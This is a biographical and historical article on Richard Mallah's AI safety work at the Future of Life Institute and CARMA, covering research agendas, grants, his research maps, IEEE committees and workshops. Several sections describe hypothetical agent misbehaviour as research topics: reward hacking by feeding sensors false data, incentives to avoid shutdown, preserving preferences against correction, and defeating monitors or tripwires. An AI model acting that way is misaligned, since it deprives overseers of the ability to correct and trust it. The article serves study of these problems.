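# Richard Mallah's AI safety work at the Future of Life Institute and CARMA

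## Joining FLI, the 2015 research priorities and the first grants

Richard Mallah is a machine learning specialist who has worked since 2014 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). He later founded the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy organisation. He works on AI safety, the effort to keep present and future AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of his work has involved mapping the field, bringing other researchers into it and applying risk management methods to it.

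According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, five people founded FLI in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Longterm Wiki lists Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director. In the early years volunteers did nearly all the work. Open Philanthropy, a funder that worked closely with FLI in 2015, considered this reliance on volunteers cheap but somewhat risky.

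Mallah was one of those volunteers, and he came from industry. He turned to the safety of advanced AI in 2010 and joined FLI in 2014, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Richard Mallah* (2025). Before that, during the financial crisis, he headed the development of enterprise risk management systems, which track a firm's exposure to loss across all its business, at the asset manager BlackRock. According to the Future of Life Institute's own undated biography, *Richard Mallah*, that job gave him an appreciation of systemic tail risks, which are rare events that can bring down a whole system. These accounts of his early career come only from biographies.

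His titles at FLI are harder to date than his arrival. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) profiles him as one of the institute's hardest-working volunteers, with a full-time job at Cambridge Semantics. Long Now Boston's *Richard Mallah*, an undated speaker's biography, gives his title as Director of AI Projects. It also mentions his map of AI safety research, which FLI published around the start of 2017, so the biography dates from about then or later. By April 2025 he was Principal AI Safety Strategist, a part-time post he held while leading CARMA.

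Both titles cover a similar mix of research about the field, analysis, advocacy and community building. In 2015 Mallah did this mostly at gatherings of AI researchers. Conn's *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015) describes him running FLI's booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where he talked with hundreds of researchers about safety. He also collected signatures in Berlin for a letter against autonomous weapons. His article on the year's AI breakthroughs was FLI's most popular to that date. In 2017 he wrote for general readers again, as one of five FLI co-authors of Aguirre, Tegmark and colleagues' *Recent Progress in AI and Efforts to Ensure its Safety*.

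### The research priorities document

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. The meeting's main product was a list of research that participants thought worth starting. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark observed that AI researchers had so far worked largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose. They wanted to add work on making AI "beneficial", meaning good for society (FLI often calls this beneficence), and "robust", meaning that the benefits come with guarantees.

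The short-term agenda covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions include which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and whether measures such as GDP per head would still capture how people fare. The legal questions include who should be liable for autonomous vehicles. The authors wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

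For computer science they set four questions, each matching a way in which a system can go wrong.

**Verification** addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" Engineers state formal requirements and try to prove that the system meets them. For example, researchers mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. This is harder for AI. Designers know how the machine that runs ordinary software works, but they only partly know the surroundings in which a robot acts, and the robot may keep learning there. A proof about such a system therefore shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

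**Validity** is the question "Did I build the right system?" Even with a sound proof, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be a poor statement of what people want. Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner require it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. It will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The designers should have required a clean floor. No proof will expose this error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

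**Security** concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites Heartbleed, a software flaw then recently in the news, and a US defence research program that was designing hardware and software together to make such flaws rarer. **Control** concerns what people can do once a system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The example given is a car that has to hand the driving back to a person.

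The long-term agenda applies the same four questions to systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Verification then has to cover systems that rewrite themselves, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious method, which is to use one formal system to verify another of similar power. Validity expands to include value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually care about. The agenda expresses doubt that anyone could write those values down in full, since the methods of the day could not produce even a literal rendering of a body of law. It also predicts that very capable systems that learn from reward would tamper with the reward signal. One possible remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior.

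For security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested "containers" to hold systems whose behaviour nobody yet trusts. Control raises a problem of incentives. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. The paper adopted the term "corrigible" for systems without this tendency and described research on building them as feasible.

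Many AI researchers at the time thought it was too early to study such systems. In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted this and replied with an analogy to insurance. Homeowners insure against fire because the chance of one is not negligible, even if they think it unlikely. Few people, they argued, could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, because similar dismissals had been wrong before. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and added in the later published version that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours afterwards.

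This reply justifies a modest budget, which is all the authors asked for, but it gives little help in choosing what to fund. Even Open Philanthropy, a sympathetic funder, thought it premature to be confident about which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, and so favoured a wide spread of projects. The AAAI panel, despite its scepticism, had agreed that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable, and such research is close to the short-term agenda.

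### Authorship, the survey and the open letter

According to a footnote in the 23 January 2015 version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford, and Tegmark drafted the initial text "with major input from Janos Kramar & Richard Mallah". The footnote also lists many more people who gave feedback. *AI Magazine* published the article on 31 December 2015, and the journal's record lists only Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as authors (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). The acknowledgements in the article as posted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) still list Kramár and Mallah for "major input". Mallah therefore contributed substantially to the first draft but was not an author of the article. Neither the January version nor the article indicates which passages or ideas came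 from him.

FLI also issued a longer companion for people looking for projects, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It divides the same agenda into much narrower questions and adds chapters on forecasting and policy. Under security, for example, it separates software, hardware and psychological containment, and it has a section on tripwires that would detect a system's misbehaviour. Its introduction thanks Jim Babcock, Steve Greidinger, Kramár, Mallah and Tegmark, all at FLI, for lists of research projects and directions, but again doesn't specify who proposed what.

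The priorities document reached most people through an open letter that FLI released in January 2015. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is a few paragraphs long. It recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI robust and beneficial, and the priorities document is attached as a set of examples. By the end of 2015, FLI counted more than 8,600 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind. Mallah signed as Director of Advanced Analytics at Cambridge Semantics, with no mention of FLI. FLI's profile of him that year credited him with winning thousands of supporters for its open letters, but didn't specify how many signed this one.

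The many signatures show broad support for a mild proposition. The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and Tegmark later wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that it "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. Someone who thought the long-term agenda was premature could still sign the letter in good conscience.

### The grants program

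Within days of the conference, Elon Musk, who had attended, gave FLI $10 million for a research program. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced the gift on 15 January. FLI then opened a competition for a first wave of grants worth about $6 million. Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed research teams to request roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and new policy centres to request up to $1.5 million. It excluded work that only made AI more capable. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

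Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March, and a panel screened them. Those who passed sent full proposals by 17 May for confidential review by outside experts, and a final panel ranked these in late June. FLI received nearly 300 applications for a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would fail for lack of money and added $1,186,000. On 1 July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winning teams, which were to receive about $7 million over three years. FLI later gave the total as $7.1 million in its annual report for 2015 and $6.5 million in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

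The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a research centre on AI strategy. Russell received $342,727 for work on value alignment, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for systems that explain their decisions to people. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 for work on the dispute over timing, modelling how funders should divide their money between near-term safety problems and those researchers could leave until later.

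Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but less pleased with the process. The schedule was tight, some applicants could not tell what was eligible, and advice to keep budgets under $100,000 may have deterred strong teams. It suspected this was partly why deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, was under-represented. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy considered four of the 37 particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It thought another eight, run by people already in the effective altruism community, would probably have gone ahead in some form anyway. It had also grown more worried about researchers who relabel existing work as safety research. By the end of 2016, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016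 Annual Report* (2017).

Mallah's role in the grant competition was mostly indirect. The call for proposals used the four technical questions and referred applicants to the survey for FLI's fullest list of topics, so it directed every applicant to ideas he had contributed. There is no sign that he ran the competition or chose the winners. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists six other people as press contacts. Open Philanthropy described Dewey as "highly involved" in administering the call and named its own adviser Dario Amodei as a member of the review panel. FLI's profile of Mallah as a volunteer covers conferences, partnerships, open letters and an article, but not grants. His biographies don't mention such a role either; the closest is Long Now Boston's "technical direction of projects", which could mean many things. FLI kept its outside reviewers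 anonymous, so he may have assessed proposals without any public record of it.

FLI opened a second round of grants in December 2017 and restricted it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Ten of the 181 teams that applied shared $2 million from Musk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), which lists Mallah among the core team but doesn't connect him to the grants. In the call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), FLI drew its list of topics from suggestions by unnamed technical safety researchers. FLI again referred applicants to the 2015 priorities and the survey, and this time also to Mallah's map of AI safety research.

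## Maps of AI safety research, 2016 to 2021

The 2015 priorities document was one of several research agendas that AI safety researchers published within a few years. The agendas overlapped but differed in their terminology and assumptions about future AI. Between 2016 and 2021, Mallah worked on a series of maps to show how the agendas' topics fit together.

Mallah presented an early version of these maps in a talk on 1 April 2016 at a machine learning conference in Sestri Levante, Italy. The slides, *AI Safety and Beneficence* (2016), list him as Director of AI Projects. He began with three kinds of factor that could turn ordinary AI into a long-term danger. "Enablers" are a system's abilities to model the world and act on it. "Confusors" make people and systems misunderstand each other. One is a badly defined score for the system to maximise. Another is "control leakage", in which signals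 such as "off" and "reset" enter the system's model of its surroundings and then its plans. "Accelerators", such as systems that can build better systems, bring on unpredictable outcomes sooner.

Mallah then arranged current research along two continua. The first, the "stack", runs between users and hardware and covers the four questions in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*: verification, validation, security and control. The second, "anchor time", starts with systems that encounter data unlike their training data, continues through machine ethics and value alignment, and ends with safer self-modification. The slides don't define anchor time, but it seems to mean the stage of AI development at which a problem matters most. Mallah added that researchers could already make progress on every thread of research. He matched the threads to 17 projects, including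 Russell's work on value alignment and Veloso's on explanations, both of which FLI had funded the year before.

Arranging a field's topics in a line represents the field poorly, because each topic has only two neighbours. Mallah's next version was a tree with links between its branches.

### The 2017 landscape

Mallah wrote the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) as input for brainstorming at Beneficial AI 2017, FLI's conference at Asilomar in California. Version 0.41 dates from 2 January 2017. A footnote names Mallah as the writer and lists 15 people who gave feedback, so his authorship is much clearer than for the 2015 priorities.

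The document is 71 pages long, with 489 references and more than 200 topics. Four of its five branches cover the four questions of 2015. The fifth, foundations, covers open problems in mathematics and philosophy, such as how an agent should reason about choices it will not make. Most entries are a paragraph or two long. They describe a problem or technique, cite work on it and often point out what remains open.

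The topics nest up to six levels deep. Under validation, for example, Mallah placed "averting instrumental incentives". Instrumental incentives push a system to gain time, power and resources, which help with almost any goal. One response is "domesticity", or giving the agent reasons to have little effect on its surroundings. This requires measures of impact, which designers can build into a penalty called an impact regularizer. At the lowest level, designers can either define the penalty in advance or have the agent learn from several tasks which side effects matter.

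The validation branch takes up more than half of the map. Mallah used it for everything that makes an agent behave well by itself, including value alignment, and kept the control branch for what human operators do.

He said that the document "borrows heavily" from four agendas. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its agent foundations agenda is about the mathematics of ideal reasoning, and its machine learning agenda applies similar concerns to systems that learn from data. The third was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which describes failures that researchers could study in the systems that existed at the time. The fourth was FLI's own priorities document.

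The summary repeats a sentence from the 2015 priorities almost word for word, and the entry on verification reuses the seL4 example. The techniques for coping with unfamiliar data come mostly from Amodei and colleagues. Mallah therefore mostly selected, arranged and summarised other people's ideas. Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor and Tegmark, among others, gave him feedback. Each of the three had co-written one of the four agendas, so their feedback provided some check on how he represented them.

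The synthesis did add something by putting related ideas from rival agendas next to each other. "Mild optimization", a MIRI topic about systems that don't push a goal to its extreme, sits beside "safe exploration" from Amodei and colleagues, since both limit the damage an agent can do while pursuing its task. Mallah also brought in topics from further afield, such as parallels between human mental disorders and AI failures, and "norm denial of service", in which an agent breaks rules faster than the mechanisms for handling violations can respond. Several headings, including "concept geometry" (how a system's concepts relate to each other) and "computational humility" (keeping an agent from overrating its own importance), already appear in his slides of April 2016 and are probably the best evidence of his own contribution.

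Mallah's map also has no branch for the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AI, which FLI had covered in 2015. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared the agendas of several organisations and found that only FLI's priorities were broad enough to include these consequences.

### What the links show

A tree can separate topics that depend on each other. Mallah connected such topics with cross-references, most of which come with a reason. In the interactive version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, topics appear as nodes and the cross-references as orange links. Readers can point at a link to see the reason, or click on a node to open its discussion.

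Three topics from three different branches show how this works:

- **Avoiding reward hacking** (validation) means preventing an agent from gaming its reward, for example by feeding its own sensors false data that earn a high score.
- **Goal stability** (foundations) means that an agent keeps its objectives as it learns or rewrites itself.
- **Corrigibility** (control) is, as in the 2015 priorities, an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown.

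Mallah called avoiding reward hacking a "crucial prerequisite" to goal stability, and goal stability a prerequisite for corrigibility. He didn't explain why, but the first likely reason is that an agent that can get more reward by tampering with its reward will do so, whatever goal its designers gave it. The second is that if an agent's objectives can drift, its willingness to accept correction can drift too.

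This helps researchers choose a problem. Someone who wants to work on corrigibility can see that a solution that works in other agents may fail in one that games its reward. An undecided researcher may prefer to start with reward hacking, because progress there also helps with the other two problems. The reward hacking entry has ten subtopics, and several are concrete enough to test. Designers can cap rewards, so that the agent has no reason to chase tiny chances of enormous ones. They can also train the reward function in advance, which keeps the agent from corrupting it during use. Another link leads to "tripwires" in the security branch. These are deliberate weaknesses with alarms, which an agent would exploit only if it were gaming its reward.

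Mallah cited no source for either prerequisite and did not indicate how strong the dependence is. The word "prerequisite" also obscures the possibility that stable goals could make an agent resist correction. In the entry on corrigibility, Mallah noted that an advanced agent has an incentive to preserve its own preferences, even when they conflict with what its developers intended. Corrigibility needs a more specific kind of stability, in which the agent remains willing to let its operators change its goals. The neighbouring entry on "utility indifference" covers research on ways for operators to switch an agent's objective without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch.

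### The case for a portfolio

Mallah drew on the 2015 priorities to argue that a portfolio of research was more prudent than favoring one line, because teams were working under very different assumptions about AI and nobody knew which would hold. Most techniques in the map were still exploratory, and he expected that researchers had yet to discover many important topics.

He also argued for a mix of practical and theoretical work. Researchers can build and test near-term techniques without first settling hard philosophical questions. Some of these techniques may carry over to much more powerful systems, and researchers can still learn what fails to scale from those that don't. He considered theory necessary too, because people need to know why a system is safe before they can be confident it will stay safe.

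Mallah argued similarly about value alignment. He thought a single short rule for machine ethics would probably have loopholes, so he favoured several indirect ways of giving a system its values.

This is a good argument for a field or a large funder, but it is less helpful to an individual. An investor with a portfolio still has to decide how much to put into each asset. Mallah's map doesn't give weights, and it presents a heading with decades of literature behind it the same way as one with a single speculative paper. The closest it comes to a ranking is a few remarks about neglect, though a neglected topic isn't necessarily important. Mallah described technical protection against misuse as "very underexplored", for example, and found extremely little research on how one algorithm could control another.

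The map's breadth was still useful. A newcomer could use it to discover topics and then follow the references. Ranking the topics would have depended on forecasting what advanced AI would look like, and forecasts in 2017 were unreliable.

There is some evidence that people used the map. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, directed the audience to it for the work that remained, and FLI's grant competition the following year referred applicants to it. Both examples come from inside FLI, and the evidence of use elsewhere is weaker. Everitt and colleagues did not include the map in their list of recent agendas and problem collections, and they relied on the 2015 priorities for FLI's position. In an undated forum thread, *Updates on FLI's value aligment map*, a reader who had found the map useful asked whether anyone had reviewed its accuracy and coverage.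 A volunteer who had worked with Mallah on a planned update replied that nobody had. Another participant thought it looked as complete as an encyclopedia entry and called it "one person's really good shot" at mapping value alignment.

### The value alignment map

FLI published a second interactive map, the *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, which adds ethics and governance to the technical material, restoring some of the breadth of the 2015 priorities. According to its introduction, producing AI that does good requires not only solving intelligence but also deciding what the intelligence is for and which rules, policies and political conditions should surround it.

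The map has no date or named author, but other FLI material suggests that it dates from around 2018. FLI's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (February 2018) presented alignment as a problem for philosophers, ethicists and psychologists as well as engineers. An undated episode of the FLI podcast, in which Perry interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, directed listeners to a "preliminary landscape" of this interdisciplinary field. The map was online by about January 2021, when the reader in the forum thread found it.

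The value alignment map's authorship is less certain. The volunteer in the thread recalled that Mallah created the map, compiled the references and wrote most of the text in 2017. That account fits the technical map, and the January 2017 paper is described in the thread as the document behind the value alignment map. Mallah's technical text probably carried over into the second map, but there is no evidence of who wrote the parts on ethics and governance.

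### The Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety

By 2019 other people were trying to build a map by consensus. The AI Safety Landscape initiative began that year at the AISafety workshop, according to the organisers of its sister workshop, SafeAI. *AI Safety Landscape* (February 2020), a set of slides by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, names Mallah among eight people from universities, industry and research institutes. It lists FLI's landscape as one of three related initiatives, alongside a body of knowledge from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme and a framework from DeepMind.

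The group wanted an interactive knowledge base with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public. Agreement was difficult, and in discussions on 6 February 2020 participants asked whether the map should include AGI at all. Some AGI problems, such as value alignment, already had counterparts in existing systems, but others would arise only in much more powerful systems and so mattered less to engineers and regulators in the near term. Participants also noticed that the draft categories left out policy and governance. People from more than a dozen organisations promised to contribute, and the group planned to release a specification within a couple of months. One of the organisers, Hernández-Orallo, published a two-page paper, *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), whose subtitle runs from short-term engineering to long-term AGI.

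The Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS) had nearly the same aims and was probably a continuation of this initiative. A directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), describes a consensus-based online knowledge base covering terminology, technologies, research gaps, and the people and groups working in each area. Mallah was the consortium's executive director in 2021. According to his Future of Life Institute biography, his earlier mapping of the field led to the appointment.

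CLAIS seems to have produced very little. The volunteer in the forum thread described a plan to expand Mallah's 2017 map, which was mostly the work of one person, into a "Body of Knowledge" with contributions from universities and companies. Design documents existed, but the volunteer never published a prototype of the interface and stopped work in April 2021. The directory still listed CLAIS as active that October. CLAIS later wound down, leaving the 2017 map as the finished product. The volunteer said only that the reasons were unrelated to the prototype.

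### The 2017 map and the field in 2025

The field soon outgrew Mallah's map. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* (2024) estimated that researchers published about 31,270 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 313% over the period. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links by research agenda. It excludes policy and misuse, and is based on only about two hours of work per entry, but it covers most of the same technical ground as Mallah's map.

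Mallah placed interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, several levels down in the control branch, under monitoring. The field has since grown enormously, and by 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had teams for it. Oversight of systems that people struggle to evaluate also became a major topic. Reward hacking and corrigibility moved from theory to experiment. For example, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether models that resist shutdown are trying to preserve themselves or are confused by ambiguous instructions.

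Other topics became less prominent, at least at the largest companies. Mallah thought that logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the consequences of facts one already knows, deserved far more attention, and he linked it to six other topics. None of the papers that Arb Research lists by title for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta is about logical uncertainty, decision theory or formal verification. This is evidence of where the big companies put their staff, but it doesn't show whether the problems remain, and smaller groups may still work on them.

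Much of the change is due to large language models. The largest group in Mallah's map, with about 50 topics, is on "increasing contextual awareness". Many of these topics are ways to give machines common sense and humanlike concepts, which AI systems in 2017 mostly lacked. Language models learned a great deal of both from text. By 2025, one working assumption behind the companies' main approach to alignment was that models learn a broadly human set of concepts.

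The map also lacks methods that only make sense for such models, including removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, steering a model by adjusting its internal activity, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mallah used "control" to mean that operators could direct, correct and stop a system, but in the 2025 review it means getting useful work from models on the assumption that they are trying to defeat safety measures. The nearest equivalents to this later sense in his map are containment and tripwires, both in the security branch.

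Arb Research doesn't rank agendas either, but many entries in its review include critiques, funders and an estimate of how many people work on them. It estimates that 10 to 50 full-time staff work on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, and more than 500 on "iterative alignment", the companies' practice of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Mallah's map included an early form of a central technique in iterative alignment: training a system on people's ratings of its actions, so that it learns to act in ways they would rate highly. The map listed it as one of ten approaches under scalable oversight without singling it out, and a ranking drawn up in January 2017 might well have put it near the bottom.

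## Standards bodies, workshops and public arguments, 2015 to 2026

Mallah's maps mainly served people already interested in AI safety, but during the same years he worked with professional bodies whose members mostly had other concerns. The largest was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has more than 400,000 members and develops technical standards. According to his FLI biography, he was on the founding team of its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems from December 2015.

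The initiative's main product is a guide for people who design AI. More than a hundred experts contributed to the first draft, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE released for public comment on 13 December 2016. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, one of eight behind the draft, and co-chaired the one on AGI and superintelligence with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer.

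### What the committees recommended

The AGI committee addressed its chapter to teams whose systems might eventually become very capable. It asked them to:

- contribute to research on concrete safety problems, such as those that Amodei and colleagues had described earlier that year;
- make their systems' reasoning understandable to human operators;
- build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe;
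- make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden gain in their own capability;
- make systems corrigible, ideally so that they help their operators when a shutdown or modification is difficult.

The committee also wanted such systems to be "safe by design". A system that is safe by design never needs its containment, tripwires or monitoring if everything goes to plan. A system with strong reasons to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions on its actions stop it from manipulating them.

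The main recommendation for organisations was to set up review boards of impartial experts who would follow a project from the start. The board and the researchers would agree in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction.

Much of this also appears in Mallah's landscape, which he finished three weeks later. The committee's description of its remit includes "control leakage", an unusual term from his April 2016 slides. But the chapter relies heavily on research from MIRI, Bourgon's employer, so it is hard to tell how much of the text Mallah wrote.

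The weapons committee, whose members included Russell and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, recommended that technical organisations accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society. It also wanted audit trails, so that someone remains accountable for what a weapon does. The committee worried that autonomous weapons are well suited to covert attacks and could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

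Ronald Arkin, a roboticist on the initiative's executive committee, is known for the contrary argument that robots could eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers. His argument depends on whether anyone can verify such behaviour before deployment. The weapons committee noted that no standards existed for verifying these designs, and that systems which keep learning are especially hard to predict.

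### Guidance and standards

*Ethically Aligned Design* is a guide, not a standard, so it does not set requirements that a product or process can be checked against. Even IEEE's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and the guide is less binding still. Organisations can adopt whichever parts they like, and its views are those of its authors, not official IEEE policy. In 2016 its proposals were only "candidate recommendations", because the contributors were still debating them.

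IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* and over 300 on the second, which it released in December 2017. The First Edition followed in 2019 with full recommendations, but IEEE left out the chapters on AGI and autonomous weapons "for timing reasons". Mallah had led the work on both subjects. He still co-chaired the AGI committee and sat on the executive committee, but Peter Asaro, a media studies scholar, now chaired the weapons committee.

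Timing is a plausible explanation for why IEEE left out the two subjects, because it also left out a chapter on extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality), which is much less controversial. The subjects may also have been too contentious, since the reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it was consistent with IEEE policy and whether it would compromise IEEE's neutrality.

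The initiative influenced standards more directly through the P7000 series, 14 projects on subjects such as transparency and data privacy. IEEE credits particular committees with inspiring eight of the projects, but it doesn't credit either of Mallah's committees. P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, is the project closest to the AGI committee's concerns, but IEEE doesn't link it to any committee.

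In 2023 the executive committee agreed on a renewed programme. IEEE now wants AI governance to go beyond mitigating risks and build in "Safety by Design" from the outset. This resembles the AGI committee's 2016 advice. IEEE is also exploring standards for generative AI. Mallah's biography at Tech Policy Press, written after he founded CARMA, lists him as a member of the executive committee, but IEEE doesn't name the committee's members in its description of the new programme.

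### The SafeAI and AISafety workshops

Mallah also helped run two series of workshops, SafeAI at the annual AAAI conference and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Both conferences attract researchers from across the field of AI. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the organisers wanted to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish good work on it. Hosting a workshop put the subject in front of AAAI's members, though it did not mean that AAAI had given up the scepticism of its 2009 panel.

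Researchers presented 22 papers at the SafeAI workshop in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. A team from IBM Research won the best paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang and two colleagues edited the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). Mallah was not one of the editors.

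He was one of eight editors for the AISafety workshop in Macao that August. Espinoza, Yu, Huang and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) has sessions on safe learning, reinforcement learning, autonomous vehicles, and "AI Value Alignment, Ethics and Bias". One paper listed in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* applies safe learning to clinical trials that adapt as results come in. Value alignment shared a session with ethics and bias, which suggests that long-term questions were a minority interest there.

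His FLI biography describes him as a co-chair of both series, and other records show how his role changed. In 2022 he was one of nine editors of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen et al., 2022), and he chaired the session on safe reinforcement learning, according to SafeAI's programme. In 2023, calls for papers on EasyChair listed him on the steering committees of SafeAI and AISafety, but not on their organising committees. He was still an editor of that year's SafeAI proceedings. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* lists a paper by Russell and three colleagues on learning a reward function from several teachers.

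Mallah's FLI biography says he served in working groups on safety and on labour and the economy at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. It gives no dates or details of this work.

### From Asilomar to Singapore

Mallah had a more prominent role at FLI's own conferences. At Asilomar on 7 January 2017 he joined a panel on what technical researchers could do immediately to improve the chances of a good outcome from advanced AI. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the other speakers as Amodei, Soares, Krakovna, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. Mallah had previously mapped the agendas of Amodei and Soares. He was also one of the conference's nine local organisers.

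Eight years later he contributed to a much larger attempt to agree on priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight, including Russell and Tegmark, had drafted a list of research topics, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), lists Mallah as a contributor from CARMA. All contributors took part as individuals, and the document doesn't attribute particular points to them.

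Tegmark and colleagues divided technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers how severe and how likely a harm is. Research in this area aims to make measurements precise and repeatable, and to let outside auditors examine a system without exposing it to theft. The document calls quantitative risk assessment an important open area, and CARMA works on it.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking the result. The definitions of validation and verification reuse the questions from the 2015 priorities.
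- **Control** covers monitoring a system after its creation and intervening when necessary. It extends to the wider AI ecosystem and to society's ability to adapt.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system.

The consensus excludes policy research but argues that rivals have reasons to cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information because an accident harms the whole industry. Tegmark and colleagues thought AI developers might likewise benefit from sharing the risk thresholds at which they would act.

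A second meeting took place in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists neither Mallah nor CARMA among the contributors, though he could have attended without being listed. The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area instead of part of the control area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report on AI agents gives principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

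### The arguments about advanced AI

Mallah has also discussed these subjects in interviews. In an undated Foresight Institute podcast from his time as Director of AI Projects, *How Aligned AI Could Help Us Create A Flourishing Future*, he talked about what the world could become if people managed to align AI. The AGI committee's December 2016 chapter gives more detail on the positions he supported in public, but it is a joint text and may not match his own opinions on every point.

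The committee argues that a mistake in a system's objective does little harm when the system is weak. The harm grows as the system becomes more capable, because it pursues the same faulty objective with more autonomy and in more areas of life. Instrumental incentives also make such a system likely to acquire resources and protect itself, unless its designers specifically discourage this.

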